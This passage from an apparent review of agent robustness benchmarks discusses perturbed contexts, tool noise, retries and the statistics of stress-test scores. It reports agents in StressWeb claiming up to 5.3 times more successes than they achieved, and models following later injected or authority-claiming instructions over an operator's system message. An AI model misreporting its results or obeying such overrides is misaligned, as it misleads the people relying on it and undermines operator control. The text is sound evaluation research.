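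One of the two benchmarks has no earlier dialogue, so for the context perturbations a model invents a plausible conversation and then perturbs it. It is unclear from the description whether the clean runs also included this conversation. If they did not, the comparison measures the effect of adding a conversation as well as the effect of corrupting it. A fair control would give the clean agent the same conversation without the edit.

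### Results across ten models

Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks in the same scaffold. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon covers work across software applications and grades each run as pass or fail. Each task had 12 perturbations, so each model had 300 perturbed runs per benchmark. The table gives scores before and after perturbation, with the relative degradation in brackets.

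| Model | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 (5.7%) | 34.0 → 29.7 (12.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 (15.8%) | 32.0 → 28.3 (11.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 (4.4%) | 32.0 → 24.1 (24.7%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 (46.6%) | 28.0 → 21.4 (23.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 (2.5%) | 32.0 → 23.0 (28.1%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 (27.4%) | 16.0 → 7.1 (55.6%) |
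| Average of all ten | 70.3 → 55.0 (21.8%) | 25.0 → 18.4 (26.4%) |

The bottom row compares average scores. Averaging the ten models' individual losses instead gives 21.6% on APEX-Agents and 29.9% on Toolathlon. Clean scores did not predict robustness well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score on APEX-Agents and the largest loss, while Kimi-K3 had the worst clean score and the smallest loss.

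Xu and colleagues attribute any difference within a pair to the perturbation. But according to their appendix, each model ran each episode only once, at the provider's default randomness, so some differences will come from run-to-run variation. This matters most for individual models on Toolathlon. GLM-5.2's clean score of 16% is four successes. With three, its relative degradation would be 41% instead of 56%.

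The average loss is much better supported. All ten models did worse on both benchmarks, whereas if the losses came only from chance errors in the clean scores, some models would have appeared to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's Toolathlon score of 34.0% is still puzzling, because it can't come from running 25 pass-or-fail tasks once each, though it would fit 17 successes out of 50. The Toolathlon result also may not represent the whole benchmark, because it covers only the 25 of 79 tasks for which the team completed every run within its computing budget.

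### Weak points, costs and unnoticed errors

For the five models with complete results on both benchmarks, the most harmful changes differed by benchmark. On APEX-Agents, changes to procedures did the most harm of any target, and redundant information did the most harm of any type of change. On Toolathlon, the most harmful target was the request and the most harmful type was missing information. Information missing from the request did far more harm there than any other combination of target and type.

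The Toolathlon result may partly reflect how readily agents ask questions, because the scoring for missing information requires the agent to ask even if the information is available elsewhere. In one APEX-Agents task, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The buyer was worth 17.1 times its yearly earnings and paid 4.5 times the target's earnings of 466 million dollars, so the answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million. The perturbation removed the 17.1 from the notes in the earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck. The agent neither asked for the figure nor looked it up, and answered 4.5 × 466 = 2,097 million. An agent that found the figure in the deck would have deserved full credit, although the stated rule requires it to ask.

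Xu and colleagues also conclude that sensitivity depends more on where a change occurs than on its type, but the evidence for this is weak. The losses caused by pairs of perturbations had an average correlation of 0.45 when the pair shared a target, 0.37 when it shared a type, and 0.39 when it shared neither. The 95% interval for the difference between the same-target and same-type correlations runs from 0.00 to 0.15.

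Success rates also don't measure the extra tokens an agent uses to recover from a bad input. Perturbation raised the average number of tokens in a successful run by 73% for Hunyuan-3-High, the only model in this analysis, and reduced successes per million tokens by 44%. The median number of tokens barely changed, and a few runs in which the agent got stuck in loops caused most of the increase in the average. An airline would therefore pay the usual amount for most requests and occasionally much more.

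The audit of 30 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all on tasks it had completed in the clean run, gives some idea of why agents fail. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two it briefly expressed doubt, and in one it identified a problem but stopped without asking the user. It never suspected that its input had been altered. In 13 cases, it accepted a corrupted value and used it in later work. Because the audit contains only failures, it can't show how often agents notice a bad input and recover.

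The audit also helps to assess how much the lack of repeated runs matters. Twenty of the failures came from Toolathlon, where the model had completed seven clean tasks. Those tasks have 7 × 12 = 84 perturbed versions, so 20 failures leave 64 successes. The model's overall score also corresponds to about 64 successes, so it must have solved almost none of the 216 perturbed versions of the 18 tasks it had failed in their clean form. If luck had played a large part, some of those 216 runs should have succeeded.

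On APEX-Agents, a fall of 41 points over 300 runs equals 123 complete failures, but the audit includes only ten. Partial credit could explain some of the difference, as could runs without a score, which the averages leave out.

### Five levels of context and conflict

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested seven families of perturbation at five severity levels. Three families concern context: irrelevant sentences, on-topic padding and conflicting instructions. The study altered 100 school arithmetic problems, and four older models answered each altered problem in a single response.

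The severity of added text is the share of the character sequence that has changed. If a problem has n characters and the tester adds a more without touching the original, this works out as

severity = a / (2n + a).

Adding as much text as the problem already has gives 0.33, and adding nine times as much gives 0.82. The scale flattens towards 1, so the same increase represents far more added text near the top than near the bottom. Each family also has its own cut-offs, so level 3 for padding may not match level 3 for irrelevant sentences.

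For conflicts, the level depends on the wording of the added instruction. Level 1 is a mild suggestion with a word like "perhaps", level 2 hints at a wrong calculation, level 3 tells the model to ignore something, level 4 imitates a system command, and level 5 claims an administrator's authority. This order doesn't depend on how often models fail, which is a strength. But the level 2 hint is false information, and levels 4 and 5 resemble an attack more than something an ordinary customer would write.

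Golsefid's stability score is the share of correct answers, with more weight on tests where more of the text changed. The collapse point is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the original problems.

| Model | Original accuracy | Stability, irrelevant sentences | Stability, padding | Stability, conflict | Collapse point, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
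| o4-mini | 0.980 | 0.966 | 0.990 | 0.871 | Level 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.934 | 0.740 | Level 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.893 | 0.683 | 0.648 | 0.692 | Level 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.723 | 0.729 | 0.776 | 0.561 | Level 4 |

Only GPT-4o-mini collapsed under irrelevant sentences (at level 1) or padding (at level 3), while all four models collapsed under conflicting instructions. Phi-4-mini appears to have done better with padding than without it, but an automatic filter had rejected some altered problems, so the padded set may have contained a larger share of easy ones. Weighting changes by how much text they alter works poorly for conflicting instructions, because a long, polite suggestion counts for more than a short order to ignore the problem.

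### Position and source of a conflict

Golsefid adds the conflicting instruction after the problem, and its position may affect the result as much as its wording. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and changed only how they reached the model. They tested 14 open-weight models on 1,080 scenarios, such as two instructions to write a file to different places. Of the replies that followed either instruction, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% did when they were in separate messages.

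Golsefid tested different models, but the pattern suggests that a conflict at the end of the message that contains the problem may be a fairly mild test. The same words in a later message could cause more failures. For the flight example, a tester should therefore state whether the old and current policy pages are in one message, and which comes first.

Developers often put the operator's rules in a system message, which models are supposed to rank above user messages. But when an operator's instruction came first in the system message and a later instruction conflicted with it, the Qwen models usually followed the later one. In tasks with tool calls or file writing, models followed the operator's instruction less often when it was in the system message than when the same text was at the start of a user message with a label naming the operator. This held for all 14 models, with and without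 reasoning where both were available.

The number of priority ranks may be another limit. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes ManyIH-Bench, a benchmark of 853 tasks with up to 12 priority levels, on which accuracy falls steadily as the number of levels increases. Replacing ranks with numerical priority scores in the same order lowered leading models' accuracy by about eight points, so the way a tester writes the priorities is part of the perturbation.

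Models that follow one of two conflicting instructions rarely mention the conflict. Laddha and colleagues report that, by a keyword count, at most 2.92% of such replies flagged the conflict or hedged. An end-state check also can't show whether the agent recognized which policy was current or simply followed the one it read last, because the database looks the same in both cases. Running each conflict in both orders distinguishes the two, because an agent that follows position will change its answer when the order of the pages is reversed.

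## Changes to tool descriptions and tool results

An agent can often check a saved note or an old policy page by calling a tool, but it usually has nothing to check the tool against. Testers can change a tool in four ways, which differ in how much warning the agent gets.

| Kind of change | Example in the flight task | What the agent sees | Does repeating the call help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The search tool's description now calls its price the full fare, although the tool still returns the extra charge | Normal results, which it misreads | No |
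| Format | The tool renames "date" to "departure_date" | The new name, or an error if it uses the old one | Only with the new name |
| Explicit failure | The search returns "503, service unavailable" | An error message | Yes, if the fault is temporary |
| Wrong result | The search lists the third flight at 60 dollars extra instead of 110 | A normal list of flights | Only if the next call returns the true price |

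The wrong result is the hardest for the agent to notice. After a 503 error, the agent knows it has no list of flights and can try again or tell the customer. If it uses an old field name, the tool rejects the call. The agent could notice the false description, because a full fare of 65 dollars would look odd beside the fare the customer originally paid. The wrong result shows an extra charge of 60 dollars, which looks normal. The flight also seems to match the whole request, since it is on the right date, has a free aisle seat and appears to cost less than 80 dollars. The agent books it, the airline charges 110 dollars, and the end-state check fails.

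The agent could avoid this mistake only with a second source for the price, such as a fare-quote tool or a repeated search that returns the true figure. Without one, the task can't be solved, and testers learn nothing about the agent from its failure. A tester who corrupts a result therefore has to leave the correct value where the agent can find it before it acts.

Studies group these changes differently. Rabanser and colleagues score faults and format changes separately. Gupta puts both on one scale with stale data, so the score doesn't show whether an agent copes better with errors it can see than with errors it can't. Xu and colleagues separated false descriptions from added and missing tools, and found the false descriptions far more harmful.

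### Noise types from logs, noise texts from a search

*AgentNoiseBench*, from the Chinese company Meituan and two universities, changes what users write and what tools return. The team chose the types of noise by labelling logs of real conversations between users and agents and keeping the patterns that were both common and harmful. User noise includes ambiguous, contradictory or redundant instructions, changes of topic, and questions that test the limits of what the agent knows or allows. The table shows the five types of tool noise, using the paper's example of a tool that looks up an economy reservation with one free bag.

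| Tool noise | Altered response |
|---|---|
| Execution failure | A 503 error |
| Incomplete response | The cabin class and the number of paid bags are missing |
| Erroneous output | First class, three bags |
| Misleading signal | A note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags free |
| Redundant information | Extra timestamps, log numbers and debugging data |

The customer in this example asks how many suitcases the reservation allows. An agent that receives the incorrect output will answer three unless another call returns the correct number.

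The logs determine the types of noise but not the exact texts. A language model G writes those, following instructions θ that the team tuned to do as much harm as possible to one reference agent, OpenAI's o3:

θ* = the θ that maximizes the loss of o3 on G(x; θ), provided that G(x; θ) is solvable.

Here x is the original task and G(x; θ) is the noisy version. The team repeatedly revised the instructions to make o3 fail more often without making the tasks impossible. It then used the same final instructions for all 24 models, so only o3 faced noise tuned to its own weaknesses.

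This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the scores don't estimate how often agents fail under ordinary noise, because the search for harmful texts picks out the worst cases within each common type. The team reasons that noise that disrupts a very strong agent will also be hard for others. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, o3 lost a smaller share of its successes than any other model under both user noise and tool noise, so the search doesn't seem to have found weaknesses peculiar to o3.

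The main experiments used a quarter of the tasks in each of τ²-bench and VitaBench, which covers services such as food delivery, with four runs per task. Several models ran both with and without reasoning, which gives 25 settings.

| Model | τ²-bench: clean | User noise | Tool noise | VitaBench: clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
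| o3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Average of all 25 settings | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The team concludes that agents of every model family are much more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise, but this conclusion depends heavily on one of the two benchmarks, τ²-bench. There, tool noise reduced successes by 34% on average and user noise by 11%. On VitaBench the reductions were 23% and 19%, and user noise did at least as much harm as tool noise in 11 of the 25 settings.

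The team also reports that reasoning gives little protection, because reasoning models tend to treat noise as meaningful and build an argument around it. With tool noise on τ²-bench, however, five of the seven models tested both with and without reasoning lost a smaller share of their successes when reasoning was on. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 0.71 to 0.48 without reasoning and from 0.73 to 0.57 with it.

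Execution failures did the most harm of any type of tool noise, lowering the average score to 0.31. They give the clearest warning, but a warning is of little use to an agent that has no other way to get the information. On the user's side, the team reports that contradictory instructions did the most harm and ambiguity had only a minor effect.

The detailed tables make these rankings doubtful. In the retail tasks, ambiguity lowered every model's score more than contradictions did. In the airline tasks, each of the 16 models has exactly the same score for limit-probing questions as for clean runs, which looks like a copying error.

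### When every step must be valid

An end-state check can reward luck. If the search tool leaves out the prices and the agent simply picks the 65-dollar flight, the database ends up correct. To exclude such runs, *AgentNoiseBench* defines stability-gated accuracy, which multiplies the final result by a verdict on each of the T steps:

score = (correct result) × (step 1 valid) × … × (step T valid).

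Every factor is 1 or 0, so one invalid step reduces the score to zero. A language model judges whether each step is consistent with the task, and its mistakes accumulate over a long run. If it wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps, independently, a flawless run passes with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, at 20 steps and 55% at 30 steps. If noise adds ten necessary steps, such as repeated calls, the agent therefore appears to lose 18% of its successes without making any mistakes.

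The judge may also penalize agents for recovering from errors. If an agent uses an old field name, reads the error and corrects its call, a strict judge could mark the first call as invalid, even though a test of tool changes should reward the correction. The judge needs to be checked against human reviewers, like the overly strict judges that Kirgis and colleagues tested. These risks don't affect the results in the table above, which are ordinary success rates averaged over the four runs.

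### Whether trying again helps

The harm a fault does depends on whether the agent can fix it by repeating the call. *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) has 5,040 tasks built from 30 simulated software interfaces, whose calls have a base success rate of 0.8. Failures include timeouts, rejected inputs and calculation errors. The agent has ten turns to finish a task.

Suppose a task needs five successful calls, each call independently has a 20% chance of failing, and the agent has ten turns. An agent that never retries succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. An agent that makes one call per turn and repeats the failed ones succeeds 99% of the time. If the task needs eight successful calls, the retrying agent's success rate falls to 68%, because only two turns are left for retries.

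The main experiment varied the instructions. Seven models, all now old, averaged 51.4% with only the essential task information, 50.8% with added advice to reason step by step, and 62.1% with a detailed plan. Ao and colleagues made the plan by using a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices with uncertain outcomes, to find the order of tool calls most likely to succeed. All of these runs had unreliable tools, so they show how much a good plan helps when tools fail but not how much the failures lowered the scores.

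Ao and colleagues also damaged the plans, for example by removing or reordering steps. The average with damaged plans was 54.3%, still slightly better than with no plan. GPT-4o-mini lost only 5.5 points compared with the intact plan, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 60.1% to 20.0%, far below the 54.3% it had scored without a plan. If the averages cover the same seven models, the other five lost about two points on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accounts for most of the overall loss.

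In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared temporary failures with lasting changes on the same tasks. They built ten websites with 149 tasks for agents that click and type, and applied six disturbances one at a time. A program scores each run by the share of checkpoints it passes, such as reaching a page or filling in a form correctly. The table gives the averages for eight models.

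| Disturbance | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Hidden, fragmented or decoy elements in the page code | 49.8% |
| Clicks and text entries fail with probability 0.35 | 46.1% |
| Elements shifted, rotated or resized | 45.8% |
| Pop-up windows | 43.0% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page explains this | 31.3% |
| Some buttons need a double click, without explanation | 26.2% |

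Retrying usually overcomes a failure rate of 0.35, since the chance of success is 88% within two attempts and 96% within three. The agents lost about 14% of their checkpoints in this condition. They lost about half of their checkpoints when a button needed a double click, because repeating the single click never worked. Without the explanation, they used an average of 82 to 98 of the 100 permitted steps, depending on the model, while people finished in about eight steps and passed every checkpoint.

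The written explanation recovered only five points, so lack of warning explains only a small part of the larger loss. Bai and colleagues attribute the loss to learned habits that the agents didn't revise. Under the double-click conditions, the agents also claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved. Few real websites need double clicks, so the size of this drop doesn't reliably predict the effect of an ordinary redesign.

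### Why studies disagree about tools and requests

*AgentNoiseBench* finds that agents are more vulnerable to changes in tools than to changes in requests, whereas Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton find that most agents handle tool faults well and lose more when requests are reworded. Both studies test GPT-5.2 on closely related benchmarks, so its results help show where the two disagree. The table gives GPT-5.2's success rate under each change divided by its success rate without changes.

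| Study | Changed requests | Tool noise or faults |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentNoiseBench*, τ²-bench | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Princeton, τ-bench airline tasks | 0.87 | 1.00 |

For this model, the studies' results are similar for changes to requests but differ for changes to tools. The Princeton figures come from few runs, so the similarity on requests may be partly due to chance. Three differences in study design could explain the gap on tools.

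- **Severity.** If the Princeton experiments used the automatic retries in the published code, an error reached the agent in only about 2% of calls, too few to show much weakness.
- **Selection.** The Princeton faults strike at random, while *AgentNoiseBench* uses noise tuned to do harm. The tuning covers user noise too, so it explains the gap between tools and requests only if it had more room to do harm in tool results. That is plausible, because a tool can return false facts, while a noisy request must still express the same goal.
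- **Retries.** A timeout at Princeton usually disappears when the software repeats the call. Repeating a call doesn't help if the tool returns the same wrong value each time.

*AgentNoiseBench* offers a fourth explanation, that a language model can use its general knowledge of language to make sense of an odd request but can't work out the true state of a database when a tool misreports it. This fits the τ²-bench results better than those on VitaBench, where noisy requests did nearly as much harm as tool noise.

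In a sample of 50 runs, the team found that user noise made the model less certain of its output at the first step, while tool noise did so from the middle of the run onwards. Noise introduced in the middle of a run also did more damage than noise at the start or the end. These measurements don't test whether tool noise is worse because the model loses reliable facts, and the team describes the uncertainty analysis as correlational.

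Only the explanation based on retries has some direct support. In *StressWeb*, the same agents' performance on the same tasks dropped far more when repeating an action couldn't help, although the double-click rule also differs from random failures in other ways. Gupta also found that temporary faults did little harm on their own. Each study's main comparison keeps the fault rate and the method of choosing noise fixed, so the explanations based on severity and selection remain untested. A tester could examine both by giving one agent the same faults at several rates, with automatic retries on and off, and by comparing tuned noise with random examples from the logs.

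### Whether robustness transfers to unseen changes

If agents fail because they have learned habits tied to particular tools, training might remove those habits, but the improvement might not extend to changes that the training didn't include. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) began with an older agent trained on recorded runs in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Renaming the agent's two actions from "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" reduced its average reward from 78.9 to 5.5.

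Their method has three steps. They first replace every tool name with a neutral one such as "function_01", so the model has to choose by reading the descriptions. They then make a second version of the tool list with new neutral names, a shuffled order and an inferior twin of each tool, such as a slower copy. Finally, they penalize the model if its choice of tool differs between the two versions. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

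D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)],

where q(a) is the probability of choosing tool a in the first version and p(a) the probability of choosing the equivalent tool in the second. If the model chooses the flight search with probability 0.9 and the booking lookup with probability 0.1 in both versions, D is zero. If the second version changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, D is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

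Tajdini and colleagues tested the trained models on 2,501 single-turn tool-calling tasks with 13 types of change held out from training. These included typing errors, misleading duplicates of tools, and cheaper or faster equivalents under unfamiliar names. The table gives accuracy on the original tasks and the average accuracy under the unseen changes.

| Training and tool names | Qwen2.5-3B: original | Unseen changes | Qwen3.5-4B: original | Unseen changes |
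|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original names | 73.3% | 40.6% | 84.8% | 76.4% |
| Standard training, neutral names | 70.7% | 49.5% | 84.6% | 73.4% |
| Varied tool lists, neutral names | 74.0% | 54.2% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Varied tool lists and penalty, neutral names | 74.9% | 56.1% | 85.0% | 80.7% |

Some robustness transferred to unseen changes, but little of it came from the consistency penalty. The smaller model's accuracy under unseen changes rose by 15.5 points, of which neutral names contributed 8.9, varied tool lists 4.7 and the penalty 1.9. For the larger model, the penalty added one point. Each version was trained only once, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

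The unseen changes partly resembled the training, because the inferior twins taught the models to compare descriptions, which they also need to do to find the cheaper or faster tool. Without the twins, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 53.6% to 48.1% on the tasks that asked for the cheaper or faster option. In another set of tasks, the request stated no preference and both tools did the same job, but the scoring still counted a call to the more expensive tool as wrong. Part of the measured gain on those tasks therefore comes from choosing the cheaper tool more often.

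The improvement didn't carry over clearly to longer tasks. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the larger model scored 76.0% on the original tools after standard training and between 72.7% and 73.7% under the three groups of changes. After training with the varied lists and the penalty, it scored 68.0% on the original tools and between 71.2% and 72.9% under the changes. The drop from original to changed tools disappeared because the score on the original tools fell, and standard training still gave slightly better results overall. The scores on the original tools come from only 50 simulations and are uncertain by 12 to 14 points either way.

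After a related form of training, the WebShop agent kept a reward of 76.0 when its actions were called "find" and "press". Its reward was zero when Tajdini and colleagues swapped the original names, so that "click" ran a search and "search" made a click. They therefore keep an adapter that gives the model neutral names whenever it runs. The adapter protects against misleading names but doesn't change the descriptions, so it would not help if the description of the flight search were false.

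Real tool collections also change more than once. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on six successive versions of a collection in which tools are removed, replaced or joined by more efficient alternatives. The best system completed 42.3% of the 1,588 tasks. Methods that let agents store what they had learned helped at first, but those gains didn't consistently lead to better adaptation as the tools kept changing.

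## What a score over sampled tasks and perturbations measures

Every result so far is an average over the specific tasks and changes tested, but readers usually want to apply it to other tasks. Whether they can depends on how the tested tasks were selected.

| Source of tasks | What the score estimates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Success on those tasks | Whether other tasks resemble them |
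| Random sample of real requests | Success on all requests from the same period | Whether later requests are similar |
| Generator program | Success on all tasks the program can produce | Whether real tasks resemble them |

### The population behind the tasks

Running an agent a thousand times on τ-bench's fixed set of 50 airline tasks would measure very precisely how it does on those tasks, but would give little evidence of how it would handle other customers' requests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) addresses this by assuming that a test's questions are drawn at random from an unseen "super-population" of questions. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is then √(s(1 − s)/n) for a score s on n pass-or-fail questions. A score of 70% on 50 tasks has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about two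 standard errors on either side. The τ-bench tasks were not drawn at random, so the true error for airline requests in general could be larger.

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 54 bug-fixing tasks after rewriting the surrounding code without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables or inserting code that never runs. Their claim is the narrower one, limited to these tasks, because their intervals hold the tasks fixed and cover only the variation between runs. They also chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved, so the results describe bugs that one strong model can fix. Average success on the original code ranged from 76% to 89%, depending on the scaffold and benchmark, which left more room for losses than for gains.

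An airline could do better by drawing 200 requests at random from last year's logs. It would have to rebuild the database and write a success check for each request, and if it dropped those that were hard to rebuild, the sample would no longer be random. The score also depends on the mix of requests. Suppose an agent completes 90% of date changes and 50% of everything else. It scores 58% on a benchmark where 20% of the tasks are date changes, but would complete 74% of real requests if 60% of them are date changes. The airline can correct for a known difference in the mix by reweighting, as long as the date changes in the benchmark resemble the real ones.

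A program can generate as many new tasks as the tester wants. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu et al., 2026) introduces MIRAGE, which generates worlds for navigation, cooking and games, along with advice for the agent. MIRAGE varies the accuracy and relevance of the advice as well as the world, so a tester can sample combinations of the two. Fu and colleagues also test agents on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic web tasks, with noisy or incomplete instructions extracted from demonstrations. These tests provide some check on whether the agents' weaknesses in the generated worlds also appear in more realistic tasks.

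### A generated benchmark in detail

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents in small, generated grid worlds, where an agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door. The agent sees only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it. For each game, the program places walls and objects at random and draws three settings uniformly: the share of squares the agent misreads (0 to 20%), the chance that a move fails (0 to 10%) and the share of squares whose contents are hidden (0 to 20%). The program also changes the world during play, for example by moving the agent to another square every 50 steps.

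A score on these games generalises to other games from the same program with the same settings. Neither the 20% ceiling on misread squares nor the uniform draw comes from records of real agents, so the score doesn't predict success in a warehouse or an airline's booking system.

| Model | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid | All 150 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% | 38.0% |
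| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% | 40.7% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute the changes in the models' ranking to how well each model's strategy suits the conditions. But each score for a single grid size comes from 50 games and has a standard error of 6 to 7 points, so chance could easily reorder the top three. On the smallest grid, Gemini 3 Pro leads by one game.

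The experiments that vary one factor at a time provide much weaker evidence because they use only five games per setting. If an agent has a 50% chance of winning at every setting, its win rates at two settings will differ by 40 percentage points or more about a third of the time. Some of the reported differences, such as moderate noise improving a model's results, may therefore be due to chance.

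A generator can also produce tasks with no solution. By default, the program places two key fragments, but the agent needs three. The third has to come from a hidden cell or from a "rule tile", which turns into a fragment at most half of the time. On a map with two rule tiles and no hidden cells, even perfect play would win at most 75% of games. Agents often won more when maps had more hidden cells. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that hidden cells prompt agents to investigate, but another possible reason is that the extra cells can contain extra fragments.

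### Four scores from the same runs

For task i, let cᵢ be the agent's clean success rate and pᵢ its average success rate under perturbation. Let C and S be the averages of cᵢ and pᵢ over all tasks. If the tester runs the agent once under each of M perturbations, let yᵢⱼ be 1 if it succeeds on task i under perturbation j and 0 if it fails. Then

mean perturbed success = S,

relative degradation = (C − S)/C,

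worst-of-M success = average over tasks of yᵢ₁ × yᵢ₂ × … × yᵢₘ (with m = M),

tail loss = average of (cᵢ − pᵢ) over the 10% of tasks where it is largest.

Tail loss is the measure that Zhang and colleagues applied to meaningless text, here extended to any perturbation.

Suppose two agents each complete 80% of clean runs on every task. Under perturbation, agent A fails every run on a tenth of the tasks and still completes 80% of runs on each of the others, while agent B's success rate falls to 72% on every task.

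| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean perturbed success | 72% | 72% |
| Relative degradation | 10% | 10% |
| Worst-of-3 success | 46% | 37% |
| Tail loss | 80 points | 8 points |

The two agents have the same average, but agent A does better on worst-of-3 success and agent B does better on tail loss. An airline that can recognise the tasks A fails and pass them to staff would prefer A, because it could then trust A with the rest. If it can't recognise those tasks in advance, A will fail some customers every time they ask.

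### Why worst-of-M success is always low

Worst-of-M success falls as M rises even if the perturbations have no effect. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent run completes all ten runs of a task only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time, so a worst-of-10 score of 35% is not evidence that this agent is fragile. Scores with different values of M also can't be compared.

How fast the score falls depends on how the agent's failures are spread over tasks. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. It fully completed 42 tasks (84%) in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none, so 87.2% of its runs succeeded. If every run had had the same 87.2% chance of success, it would have completed only about 50% of the tasks in all five runs. Other agents vary much more from run to run. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored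 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

A fair baseline for worst-of-M success is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in all M clean runs (pass^k with k = M). The difference between the two is the drop in success that the perturbations could have caused.

Without this baseline, the score can't distinguish between two different weaknesses. Suppose the tester draws ten rewordings of the flight request at random and runs each once. One agent fails 10% of runs whatever the wording. Another always fails on 10% of possible wordings and always succeeds on the rest, including the original. Each has a 35% chance of completing all ten runs. In ten runs of the original request, the first agent still has a 35% chance of succeeding every time, while the second is certain to. Repeating each rewording would also distinguish the agents, because only the second would get the same result every time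 it saw the same wording.

### The noise floor

Many stress tests count the tasks that an agent completes in a clean run and then fails in a perturbed one. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on every run and the perturbation has no effect. The clean run succeeds and the perturbed run fails in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of pairs, which is the noise floor for that count. In another 21% of pairs the clean run fails and the perturbed run succeeds, so the average success rates stay equal. A tester who reports only the first 21% will find an effect that doesn't exist. So will a tester who perturbs only the tasks that succeeded in a single clean run, because the agent's success rate on those tasks will appear to fall from 100% to 70%.

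The tester can estimate the floor by repeating the clean runs. If a task succeeds in c of r clean runs, then the chance that one randomly chosen run succeeds and another fails is

c(r − c) / [r(r − 1)].

For a flight change that succeeds in six of eight runs, this is 12/56, or 21%. Averaging over tasks gives the floor for the whole test. For GPT-6 Astra in *cua-speedrun*, the floor is only 0.8%, because nearly every task either succeeded in every run or failed in every run.

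A floor from one set of tasks doesn't apply to another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measured the consistency with which repeated runs met a minimum standard. It was 0.86 over all tasks but 0.73 for one of them. Configurations with higher scores varied less.

Chance gains and losses cancel out in a comparison of average success rates, but not in tail loss, because the tester picks the tasks with the largest measured losses, and those include the unluckiest ones. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on every run, the perturbation has no effect, and the tester does ten clean and ten perturbed runs on each of 100 tasks. The measured losses on individual tasks will have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, and the worst tenth of tasks will show an average loss of about 36 points. With 40 runs of each kind per task, the false loss is still about 18 points.

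Zhang and colleagues correct for this with a bootstrap, which creates artificial data by redrawing from real data. For each question, they redraw from its 20 clean results, with repeats allowed, to form eleven groups. One group represents the clean runs, and the other ten represent the runs after the ten contexts. Because every result comes from a clean run, the true effect in the artificial data is zero. They calculate instability and tail loss from this data, average each over many repetitions, and subtract the averages from the measured values.

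As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, this subtraction does not give an unbiased estimate of the effect. Instability is the average size of the changes, and noise inflates it mostly where the true change is small. If the true change is zero and noise moves the measurement up or down by 10 points, the average size is 10 instead of zero. If the true change is a loss of 60 points, the same noise gives losses of 50 or 70, which still average 60, so subtracting a floor of 10 would wrongly give 50. Zhang and colleagues also measured tail loss on a separate half of the trials, which avoids much of this problem.

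*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. An agent tester can check any score the same way by running the clean tasks twice as often, labelling half of the runs "perturbed" and putting them through the full analysis. Any measured degradation then comes from noise or from the method.

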